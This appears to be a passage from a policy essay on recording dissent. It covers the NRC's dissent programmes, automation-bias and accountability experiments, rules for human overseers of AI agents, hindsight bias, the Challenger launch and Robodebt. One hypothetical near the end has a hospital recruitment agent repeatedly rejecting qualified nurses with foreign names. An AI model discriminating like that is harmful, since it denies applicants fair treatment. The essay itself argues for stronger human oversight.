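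The agency explains the low numbers by saying that informal conversations resolve the vast majority of disagreements. This is plausible, since engineers often argue about drafts without filling in forms. But the numbers would also be low if people were afraid. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* describes a focus group in which many participants thought there was an unspoken understanding that staff would agree. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), John Harrison, who led an internal review of both procedures, rejected the number of cases as a measure of effectiveness because it could rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

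### Were 15% of staff willing to object, or unwilling?

Surveys of the whole workforce might help to show whether staff who don't dissent are content or afraid, but published accounts contradict each other about one of the main results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing professional opinion programme, while the NRC's 2014 account reports that 15% would be unwilling.

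The agency's version is right. The NRC released the 2015 survey results in an appendix to a study of reprisals, with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). About 62% of staff said they would be willing to use the procedures. For non-concurrence, 13% said they would not, and for differing professional opinions, 16% said so. The rest were unsure. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists and was one of the NRC's most persistent critics, had also read the earlier surveys correctly. In *Chillin' at the NRC* (2015), he described a steady 15% who would not use the programme.

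The correct figure is less alarming, but 82% of the unwilling staff said they feared negative consequences. That is about 12% of everyone who answered. The survey did not cover why undecided staff hesitated. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) reports that 70% of staff responded, and people who distrust management may be less likely to respond.

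In the previous survey, the two dissent procedures scored lowest of 20 topics. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2012 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2013), 59% of answers about them were favourable, compared with 85% for how clearly staff understood their responsibilities. The agency did better than the average American employer on most topics where a comparison was possible, so its employees were not unhappy in general, which makes their doubts about formal dissent more notable.

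### Did objectors suffer for it?

Government Executive (2014) reported that 25% of staff who had filed formal objections said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards. Only 32% said their agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

The evidence on whether objecting hurt people's careers is inconclusive. Government Executive also reported that the inspector general had substantiated several claims of poor performance reviews after objections. The 2010 audit had confirmed that three objectors received lower scores in the next rating period, but found nothing in the appraisals to connect the scores with the objections. This does not clear the managers, because a manager who wanted to punish somebody would be unlikely to write that down. To find out whether objectors fared worse, the auditors would have needed to compare them with similar colleagues who had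 not objected.

The reprisal study looked for formal complaints and found what appeared to be five in three years. Its figures could not show whether any of them were true, and a complaint passed between offices might have been counted more than once. The true number of reprisals could be much higher, because people who fear retaliation for objecting may also fear it for reporting retaliation. The agency had no specific procedure for investigating reprisals against dissenters. Its anti-harassment policy covered harassment based on characteristics such as race, sex or age, but not harassment for disagreeing about reactor safety.

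The study also asked objectors directly, but there were so few of them that the agency blacked out the results to protect their identities. Lochbaum obtained an uncensored page and, in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), inferred from percentages such as 11% and 22% that nine people who had filed differing professional opinions answered the first survey. Everyone who answered the second survey reported a negative consequence, but that may have been only one person.

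The NRC's own 2014 account is much more positive about the experience of what appear to be the same nine people. All nine said management had heard their views, seven said it had fully considered them, and six had received an award. Both accounts can be true, since colleagues can stop inviting someone to meetings even if she has won an award. But with only nine people, one changed answer moves a result by 11 percentage points, and three other objectors still at the agency did not reply.

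Lochbaum argues that the NRC had a "chilled work environment" by its own definition, which requires only that several people perceive that managers discourage or punish dissent. He has a strong case on the wording. In the 2015 survey, 20% of staff had heard of someone who experienced a negative reaction to a differing view in the past year. The study was more cautious, concluding that the data did not conclusively show a chilled environment or widespread reprisals. They disagree partly because the definition is so broad that two people with that perception could satisfy it in an agency of more than 3,000.

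Staff views on speaking up improved over the longer term. In 1994, only 25% of staff thought the climate for using the differing professional opinion programme was good, and some called filing an opinion "suicidal to your career". The share who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with no significant change between 2009 and 2015. The procedures may not have caused the improvement, because the agency was also changing its training and management. Congress later required the NRC to report on its progress in responding to the reprisal study, which it did in the *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*.

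### Which procedures changed decisions?

The best evidence that recorded objections sometimes improve decisions comes from the NRC, but it is thin. Seven of the nine people who answered the first survey about differing professional opinions said the process had added value to the final decision. They were judging their own cases, and "added value" might mean a better explanation of the same decision. The agency also gives awards to employees whose objections improve an outcome, but the awards don't show how many decisions changed.

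Harrison's review collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. The NRC's tracking data could confirm complaints about delay, but had nothing specific to the other concerns, such as the independence of reviewers or the quality of reviews. The review also compared the NRC with other organisations, and found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the drug-approval centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) measured the performance of their dissent procedures only through staff surveys. At the FDA, a decision-maker who rejects a recommendation must explain why in a memo, and survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible. This is evidence that staff liked the change, but they might have liked it even if the decisions had stayed the same.

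Managers and staff interviewed for Harrison's review largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because employees should be able to state a disagreement formally and get an answer. This is a reasonable justification, but it also means the NRC could keep the procedures indefinitely without anyone learning whether they make nuclear plants safer.

British directions serve partly to change decisions and partly to assign responsibility. Having to sign one gives the minister a reason to reconsider, but the published letters record only the cases in which the minister went ahead. The letters show Parliament who chose to spend the money, and in the Pergau case the record helped expose an unlawful decision afterwards. German law also makes superiors reconsider, at up to two levels, but its clearest effect is to move responsibility to the person who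 confirms the order. The American directors' rule is the most effective of the three at identifying who agreed, but it gives people the least reason to reconsider because a director can satisfy it by dissenting after the vote.

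## Should overseers be required to state their objections in advance?

An organisation could adopt any of four rules for the people who oversee its AI agents.

| Rule | What the overseer must do | What it means if she writes nothing | What an objection does to the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right to object | Nothing; she may object, and the organisation must not punish her | Very little | Nothing, unless somebody chooses to act on it |
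| Duty to object when in doubt | Speak up if she has doubts | She had no doubts, or she broke the rule | Nothing, unless somebody chooses to act on it |
| Duty to state a view | Write "agree", "object" or "cannot judge" on every major action | She broke the rule | Nothing, unless somebody chooses to act on it |
| Halting objection | Depends on which other rule applies | Depends on which other rule applies | The action waits until someone with authority answers |

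An organisation can add the halt to any of the other three. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention one such combination from rocket launches, where the controller asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Every station has to state a view, and an objector can stop the countdown without first winning an argument.

### What a duty adds to a right

Early objections are useful mainly because a warning can prevent harm only if it comes before the agent acts. All four rules allow early warnings, so the case for requiring them depends on whether a requirement would produce more of them.

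Suppose Mara reviews 1,000 major payments in a year and has doubts about 50. If she only has a right to object, she might write up 10 of these doubts. She would then have privately doubted 40 of the 990 payments she didn't object to, or about 4%. If she has to state a view on every payment and is honest about 45 of her doubts, she agrees in writing to 955 payments and doubts only 5 of them, or about 0.5%. The hospital can rely much more on her written agreement than on her silence. The figures are invented, and the argument assumes that people are more candid when asked directly.

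If overseers only have to object when they have doubts, their silence is less informative than a written "agree", because only the overseer knows whether she had doubts. If a payment proves fraudulent and she says she noticed nothing, it is hard to show that she broke the rule. If she wrote "agree", she can be questioned about that statement. Most people probably also find it harder to write something false than to leave a form unopened.

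Requiring everyone to state a view also helps junior staff, who would otherwise have to raise disagreements unprompted. When everyone must answer the same question, no one seems difficult for answering it. This could matter in an organisation like the NRC, where about one in eight staff said they would avoid a formal dissent procedure for fear of the consequences. But a manager who requires staff to state their views can still be annoyed by what they write.

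The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. This favours requiring overseers to state a view, as long as they must give a written reason whether they agree or object.

### Does expecting to answer for a decision make people more careful?

Supporters of this requirement also hope that people will judge better if they know they must explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on accountability and found that it can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know, and when that audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a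 legitimate reason to ask.

People who learn that they are accountable only after committing themselves put their effort into defending what they have done, which favours asking overseers for objections before execution. But people who already know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its view instead of thinking the question through. Mara knows that her manager wants the supplier paid today, so if he is her audience, accountability may make her more obliging. *Do the Right Thing* found something similar in a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate.

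Lerner and Tetlock also compared accountability for the process of deciding with accountability for the outcome. People who expect to be judged on how they decided tend to weigh the evidence more evenly, while those who expect to be judged only on results may keep investing in a failing project in the hope of proving themselves right. But employees judged on process can learn to produce the paperwork of a careful decision without making one. Tetlock later helped to run a ten-month forecasting tournament in which people judged on their accuracy made better forecasts than people judged on their reasoning. A hospital could use both kinds of accountability by judging each objection on the reasons given and using planted forgeries to measure each reviewer's overall accuracy.

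The experiments closest to overseeing a machine began with a simulated flight. Students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, reported their position on a map and watched several gauges. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong. Skitka reported in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six instructions from the aid that their gauges contradicted.

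Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then used simulated flights to test whether accountability reduces these errors. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that participants who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. The benefit appeared when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is the best experimental support for making overseers explain themselves.

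The effect has not been reliable, though. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* had a better result with 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors unless the researchers had made them accountable.

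Ordering people to check a machine seems to achieve little. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Students whose training only mentioned that they could verify the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of six wrong ones, while students told that they *must* verify them followed 3.31, a difference that could be chance. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. Teaching students about the errors people make with automation did help, reducing the number to 2.59. A hospital would therefore probably gain little by adding "You are responsible for checking this payment" to its approval prompts.

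Tests with AI advice have had similar results. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose job applicants using an AI dashboard that had misjudged three of the ten candidates for each post. The researchers told one group that they were legally required to verify the assessments, were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These participants reported feeling more responsible than the others, but they did not check more. Another group, who were warned that such systems make errors, did check more. Participants who checked more tended to choose better candidates. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of responsibility.

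Requiring a reason for each decision helped students reject flawed AI suggestions in one experiment. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave 129 university students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Half the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other half also had to briefly justify each decision in writing. Requiring a justification reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions was 81% without the justification and 86% with it, so students were not just rejecting more suggestions regardless of quality.

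The students answered anonymously in a class exercise, so fear of consequences is unlikely to explain the result. Putting a reason into words, or just taking longer, probably made them look more closely. But many of the reasons were empty. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". About 16% of those who had to give reasons still accepted everything. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a payment reviewer would normally see.

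Timing also seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Spanish participants judged the guilt of fictional defendants with mistaken advice from an AI system. They made more errors when they saw the advice before making their own judgement. An approver has to see the agent's proposal, but she can give her view of it before hearing her manager's.

Most of these participants were students with little at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where specialists did tasks like those in their own work, so a requirement to state objections might help experienced payment clerks less. More direct evidence may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a preregistered experiment, due to run until December 2027, that varies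 whether people are accountable for an AI tool's errors. For now, the results support asking for a reason on each major action, but give little support to merely telling someone that she is responsible. None of these experiments tested whether people write better objections when an objection can stop the action.

### Objections written for self-protection

If an objection protects its author from blame, she has a reason to object to everything. Suppose writing an objection costs her c, the chance that the payment is harmful is p, and the objection would reduce the penalty she suffers after a harmful payment by R. Looking only at her own interests, she should object whenever

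p × R > c.

Suppose an overseer who approves an AI agent's payments spends 1 euro's worth of her time on each objection, and being blamed for a fraud would cost her 50,000 euros through the loss of her job. If one ordinary payment in 20,000 is fraudulent and an objection excuses her completely, each objection is worth 2.50 euros to her. It is then in her interest to object to every payment, including those she thinks are fine. Hundreds of identical warnings would make her real ones hard to find and weaken the record as evidence.

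If the objection removes only a tenth of the penalty, it is worth 25 cents to her on an ordinary payment, which is no longer worth the effort of writing it. On a payment to a newly changed account, where the chance of fraud might be one in 500, the same objection is worth 10 euros, so she still has a good reason to write it. Partial protection therefore discourages routine objections without discouraging those about risky payments. These figures are also invented, and no employer could set the protection so precisely, but the calculation shows why complete protection is a bad idea.

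The problem arises under all four rules. It is least serious when an objection halts the action, because a reviewer who stops every payment soon has to explain the delays to colleagues whose suppliers are waiting to be paid. It is most serious when she can object and approve in the same minute with no consequences for anyone. Requiring a checkable fact in each objection also helps, because it prevents reviewers from relying on a stock phrase. The hospital could compare how often each reviewer's objections lead to a correction, but it should not punish reviewers for a low rate, because they would then raise only the doubts they were already sure about.

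### Reprisals, lawsuits and surveillance

An overseer who fears her manager might not use a right to object, and a duty to object when in doubt leaves her worse off because her silence becomes misconduct. A duty to state a view gives her some protection but can also push her into writing a false "agree", which would later count against her. An objection that halts the agent's action is likely to cause the most resentment because it holds up other people's work.

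Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will push the red button if pushing it carries a penalty. A ban on retaliation is necessary but hard to enforce. Letting reviewers answer "cannot judge" without having to prove it would also help, as would sending objections to someone who does not write their appraisals. A hospital that cannot offer even these protections should not require reviewers to state their objections in advance, because frightened people would make false statements.

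Company lawyers may also object, because a written warning can become evidence against the organisation in a lawsuit, and they may advise staff to telephone instead. The legal risk is mostly to organisations that ignore good warnings. An organisation that responded sensibly can use the same record in its defence. Without a record, employees can still testify about what they told their managers, but the court has to rely on their memories.

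The reviewer has a better reason to worry than her employer, because her written objection can be used against her if she then approves the action. Legislators could bar claimants and employers from using the objection against her personally while still allowing its use against the organisation. American law already does something similar for the NTSB's accident reports. The rule would need an exception for people who take part in the wrongdoing, because otherwise a dishonest clerk could protect herself by objecting to her own fraud.

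A duty to state a view also produces a detailed file on each worker. At ten statements a day over 220 working days, Mara would write 2,200 a year, enough for a manager to rank her by speed, accuracy and how often she disagreed with him. A right to object creates hardly any such data. If the hospital needs the statements, it could show them to auditors and the person deciding on the action, and give line managers only totals for the whole team. It should also not use the statements in pay decisions.

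### Delay, and duties without power

Only a halting objection necessarily causes delay. The delay is small if few actions are on the list and somebody is available to answer, as the earlier calculation of ten statements a day suggests. The halt should end when the decision owner answers, even if the objector remains unconvinced. Otherwise, any reviewer could permanently block an action, such as a hospital's purchase of medicine.

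Sometimes waiting does more harm than acting. Suppose a security agent at the hospital sees an intruder copying patient records and wants to disconnect a server. The agent should disconnect it first and let people object afterwards, because the hospital can reconnect the server later but cannot take back records the intruder has already copied.

The hardest objection to answer is that any duty shifts responsibility down to people with little power. Once Mara has a duty to object, her employer can claim after every fraud that she failed to meet it. This is how an overseer becomes a moral crumple zone. The problem would be worse if she had only 72 seconds to review each payment.

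This criticism is fair if the duty comes with no obligation on managers. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if a record cannot change anything, "the name is decoration". The hospital should therefore impose a duty on Mara only if it also gives her time to check, lets her say that she cannot judge, and requires somebody with authority to answer her. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* also argues that a right to override a system must work in practice, not just exist formally. Without these conditions, a right to object is fairer, although it will produce fewer warnings. Even with them, the duty should cover only what a reasonable reviewer could have noticed in the time she had.

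### How Washington made room for its dissenters

A person can be allowed, and even regularly invited, to object without affecting anything. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States was escalating the war in Vietnam. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked what had happened to the officials who doubted the policy.

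Some of the doubters kept quiet to protect their "effectiveness", the reputation that got an official into important meetings. An official would give way today in the hope of having more influence tomorrow, and he could reason the same way the next day. Resigning would have meant losing whatever influence he had. Others did speak, and their colleagues neutralised them through what Thomson calls the "domestication of dissenters". George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. The others asked him to speak from time to time, but the escalation continued. Thomson supposes that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and the others about having listened. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he himself enjoyed it when his superior called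 him his "favorite dove".

The administration also used doubters to defend the policy, because it thought they were good at calming critics. One senior colleague who doubted the war spent three-quarters of his time on public relations for it. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried and failed to have a question mark added to the title.

This is one participant's account, written while he opposed the war, and it cannot show what would have happened without any dissent. Thomson concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. But it is easy to imagine the same thing happening at the hospital. If Mara objects every week, her manager may start calling her "our pessimist", write "noted, thanks" under each objection and approve the payment anyway. An auditor would find a complete record of dissent, and the manager might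 sincerely believe he encourages it.

Asking everyone for a view makes it harder to turn one person into the official doubter. Requiring whoever overrides an objection to answer its specific point and state what they expect to happen would also help. Thomson recalls that in 1964 some planners of the air strikes thought six weeks of bombing would lead North Vietnam to ask for peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if it did not, the answer was four more weeks of bombing. A written forecast with an expiry date would have required the planners to make the case for bombing again after six weeks, with the failed forecast in front of them.

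A similar rule would suit an agent's standing permissions. Suppose a reviewer objects to letting the agent change bank details, and the manager replies that false requests will be rare, at most one a month. The permission should then lapse automatically after the second false request in a month, unless someone outside his department renews it. A later review would come too late for a single payment, so the payment has to be halted before it goes through. The manager could still answer every objection in ten seconds. The hospital would discover this only if somebody outside his department read a sample of his answers and counted how many decisions had changed.

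### When someone objects and then approves

In the original case, Mara doubted the payment but approved it. Suppose that this time she writes down her objection first, her manager tells her to go ahead, and she clicks approve. The hospital could treat her objection as forfeited, as many American states do with directors who vote yes. It could release her from responsibility, as German law does with officials who carry out a confirmed order. Or it could hold both her and her manager responsible.

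Forfeiture is simple, and it keeps approval meaningful. But Mara, unlike a director, has a manager telling her to approve. Forfeiture would also leave her worse off than a colleague who had the same doubts and wrote nothing, because her note proves she saw the danger. Reviewers would soon learn to keep their doubts out of the record.

Releasing people from responsibility when they object encourages them to speak, but by the calculation above it would also encourage them to object to everything and then approve it. Release is more reasonable in the German system because a superior has to confirm the order and becomes responsible for it. If Mara were released as soon as she wrote her objection, nobody would have taken over the decision from her.

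For major actions, the procedure described earlier avoids the choice, because when Mara objects, the decision passes to someone with the authority to make it. She is then accountable for the quality of her objection, including anything she knew and left out, but not for the approval.

If an organisation cannot separate the roles, perhaps because it has only two employees, shared responsibility should be the default. Mara would answer for approving a payment she doubted, and her manager for telling her to do it. The consequences for her should depend on the same things as her blame, mainly how specific her objection was, what answer she received and what she would have lost by refusing.

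The hospital should put Mara's protection in writing before anything goes wrong. It could promise not to dismiss her, or try to recover its loss from her, because of a danger she had clearly reported to someone who could stop the payment. The promise would not bind a prosecutor or a supplier who sued her, and it should not cover fraud she took part in.

### Which rule suits which action

A right to object is usually enough for actions that people can easily undo. If the purchasing agent files an invoice under the wrong department, someone can move it the next day. Reviewers who dislike how the agent files invoices can still object to its standing permission to file them.

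An action may be reversible only for a while. The hospital can correct a supplier's bank details at no cost until the first payment goes to the new account, so it should treat the change as irreversible or block payments to that account until somebody has confirmed the change. Emailing a journalist is technically similar to emailing a colleague, but a mistake is easy to put right only with the colleague.

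When an action is serious and cannot be undone, overseers should be required to state a view, and the action should halt if any of them objects or cannot judge it. Examples include large payments to new accounts, deletions without a backup, and the release of confidential records. Requiring a view brings out doubts that people might have kept to themselves, and the halt gives someone time to respond. Since an unanswered objection blocks the action, the hospital should arrange cover in advance for cases where missing a deadline would cause serious harm, such as an urgent order for blood.

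Actions that may be illegal need a different rule, even when they are reversible. An overseer who has reason to think that an action is unlawful should be required to object, whether or not it is on the list of major actions. Her objection should halt the action until someone with legal knowledge, outside her manager's chain of command, has answered it. If the answer is reasonable and she has no sign that it is wrong, she should be able to rely on it, since most reviewers are not lawyers. But if the action is plainly a crime, she should refuse to approve it, and a superior's confirmation should not release her from that duty.

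Jonas, who approves the recruitment agent's rejections, might notice that it keeps turning down qualified nurses with foreign names. The hospital could reverse those rejections by inviting the nurses to interview next week, so a rule that held back only irreversible actions would let the rejections go out. Jonas should have to report the pattern, and the hospital should hold the remaining rejections until someone has checked whether the agent is discriminating.

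## When does a later claim of dissent inform, and when does it shield?

However an organisation collects objections before an AI agent acts, some people will not claim to have opposed the action until it has caused harm. Such a claim may be true, a lie, or an honest mistake. A mistake is hard to detect because the person making the claim believes it.

### Why honest people misremember their doubts

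People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) by giving students in Israel short accounts of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read how the event had ended, each with a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been.

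Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. A false ending also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Across all the events, reading an ending raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

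Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students tried to guess what people who did not know the ending had answered, and overshot by 8.7 points. An auditor who tries to imagine what a reviewer could have known faces much the same task as those 94 students.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats. After a fraud, a reviewer might likewise remember that an odd email address made her uneasy, though she hardly noticed it at the time.

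Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Later the students tried to recall their estimates. About three-quarters of them generally remembered giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though chance could just about explain the difference. Unlike the students, a reviewer may have something to gain from misremembering, such as keeping their job.

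Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and the effect was only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The catalogue counts a 2024 work as another failure, but that work's title and summary are so similar to those of *Hindsight Bias* that both may describe the same study.

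The effect of hindsight bias on memory matters most here, and it can appear even when other parts of the bias do not. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people who learned an outcome remembered their expectations as closer to it than they had been, although they now rated the outcome as less foreseeable than before. The wording of the question can also reduce the bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people put the chance of the actual outcome at an average of 59% when researchers asked for a judgement in hindsight, and the same people put it at 49% when the researchers then asked for a judgement in foresight.

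None of these experiments was about objections, but a reviewer who gave fraud a 2% chance might later remember giving it 10%, and honestly say she was against the payment. An investigator should therefore take her statement early, preferably before she learns how the fraud worked, and ask what she saw and did before asking how worried she was.

### How much a later claim proves

Suppose 1,000 people each approved an action that did harm. Two hundred of them, whom we'll call objectors, disagreed with the action before it ran, whether or not they told anyone. An investigator who knows nothing else about an approver should give her a 20% chance of being an objector.

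Suppose also that 90% of the objectors later claim to have disagreed, and so do 60% of the others, because they are lying or misremembering. That makes 180 true claims and 480 false ones, so a claim raises the chance from 20% to only 27%. In general, if O means that the approver really objected and E is the evidence,

P(O | E) = P(E | O) × P(O) / [P(E | O) × P(O) + P(E | not O) × P(not O)].

The table applies this formula to other kinds of evidence. All the figures are invented.

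| Evidence | Objectors it fits, out of 200 | Others it fits, out of 800 | Chance that she really objected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A later claim | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| A prior record, where recording is voluntary | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| No prior record, where recording is voluntary | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| No prior record, where a duty makes 90% of objectors record | 20 | 760 | 3% |
| A prior record under that duty, where half the others file defensive objections | 180 | 400 | 31% |

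A prior written objection is better evidence of dissent than a later claim, mainly because few people who agree with an action write an objection to it. Objectors are more likely to claim dissent later than to record it beforehand, but this matters much less. If half of the people who agree start filing objections to protect themselves, a prior objection becomes almost as weak as a later claim.

A duty to record objections makes silence count against the person. If she wrote nothing and later says she disagreed, her claim raises the chance that she really did disagree from about 3% to about 4%. Counting silence against her is reasonable only if people could safely obey the duty. If fear of their managers means that just 10% of objectors write anything down, silence lowers the chance that she disagreed from 20% to 19%, and an investigator should more or less ignore it.

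### Questions to ask about a later claim

The 27% is for a bare claim. Most real claims come with details, and an investigator can ask six questions about them:

- Did the disagreement leave traces at the time? These may be emails, drafts or the memories of colleagues, and trusted timestamps can help to date them.
- Is it specific? "I had a bad feeling" fits any disaster, while "the new account was in the wrong country" fits very few.
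- Did it reach somebody who could have stopped the action?
- What did the person do next? She might have refused, repeated the warning, or helped to carry out the action and defended it.
- Who benefits if people believe the claim? A claim that damages the person making it, or that an opponent confirms, deserves more trust.
- Does it reveal a fact that others can check? Such a fact is useful even if the investigator distrusts the witness.

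The answers to some of these questions can support a claim while the answers to others weaken it. If a reviewer complained to her husband about a payment, his memory of the complaint is some evidence that she had doubts. But he could not have stopped the payment, so telling him does little to excuse her approval.

### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, tried to stop the next morning's launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal in time. In a conference call with NASA managers, the company recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. The Presidential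 Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed the argument from charts and testimony.

NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, and one of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by it. Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke apart just over a minute into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

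Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he had opposed the launch, and the evidence for this is excellent. The charts with the temperature limit predate the launch, and the Online Ethics Center says that six months before it he sent a memo to Bob Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering. His objection was specific, because he had inspected a booster from the coldest earlier flight and found jet-black grease where hot gas had blown past a seal. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager who had argued against the engineers, confirmed that they had recommended a delay, even though this made his own decision look worse. When Boisjoly's managers began to change their minds, he showed them photographs of the damage and stopped only when he saw that nobody was listening.

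But when NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed with launching, nobody spoke up. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that he had made his case and accepted management's right to decide. An investigator who knew only about the last few minutes would have concluded that everyone agreed.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, is a harder case. He testified that he had argued for delay while his colleagues conferred. He also said he had told NASA that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified limits. By his account, he said this to people who could still stop the launch, though the remark could sound self-protective. Mulloy and Hardy remembered him saying during the call that a second ring might seal if the first failed, which seemed to support launching.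 Mulloy agreed that McDonald had raised other reasons for delay after the call, including ice on the launch pad.

The Presidential Commission accepted McDonald's account in its chronology. According to the Online Ethics Center, he had alerted investigators to the conference call himself. This made his account easy to check, because the call had 34 participants, many of whom had reasons to contradict him.

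Mulloy also made a claim that could be checked. When asked whom he had told about the history of O-ring problems, he answered "Everyone, sir", and said that the review records for the flight would show it. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the problems in several inches of those records.

A dispute about ice before a shuttle launch shows how a real doubt can become a weak objection. Rocco Petrone ran the Rockwell division that had built the shuttle's orbiter. He testified that Rockwell had considered it unsafe to fly, and that before the final meeting he had told his managers at the launch site to make sure NASA understood this. By their own account, the managers said at the meeting only that Rockwell could not assure NASA it was safe to fly. NASA's Arnold Aldrich took this as a small extra risk and went ahead. The Presidential Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous,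 but it also doubted that NASA had considered the warning properly. The ice did not cause the accident. Petrone's claim is good evidence of what he believed but poor evidence that anyone told NASA to stop.

### What officials told the Robodebt inquiry

Robodebt was an automated system that the Australian government used from 2015 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and was unemployed for the other half. The system would calculate her income as 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, so she would appear to have hidden income while on benefits. If she could not disprove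 this, the government would demand money back.

In 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts based on it and repaid people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents, so it could compare what officials remembered with what they had written.

Some objections were plain in the documents. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes the correspondence of Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who complained that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", she wrote. Her objection was specific, and she made it while the robodebt scheme was running. But she was writing to her supervisor and a help desk, who could hardly have ended a national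 programme.

In January 2015, an official named Kimber drafted an email stating that existing policy and legislation did not support the proposal. Somebody later toned down the wording. The draft is good evidence of what Kimber thought, but an investigator would need the version that was sent to find out what warning the recipients received.

Other claims of dissent need more support. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a former government lawyer, was one of several officials who told the inquiry they had questioned the scheme. That could mean anything from writing a formal legal opinion to making a remark in a corridor, so an investigator would have to ask Gladman which legal defect he identified, whom he told and what they answered.

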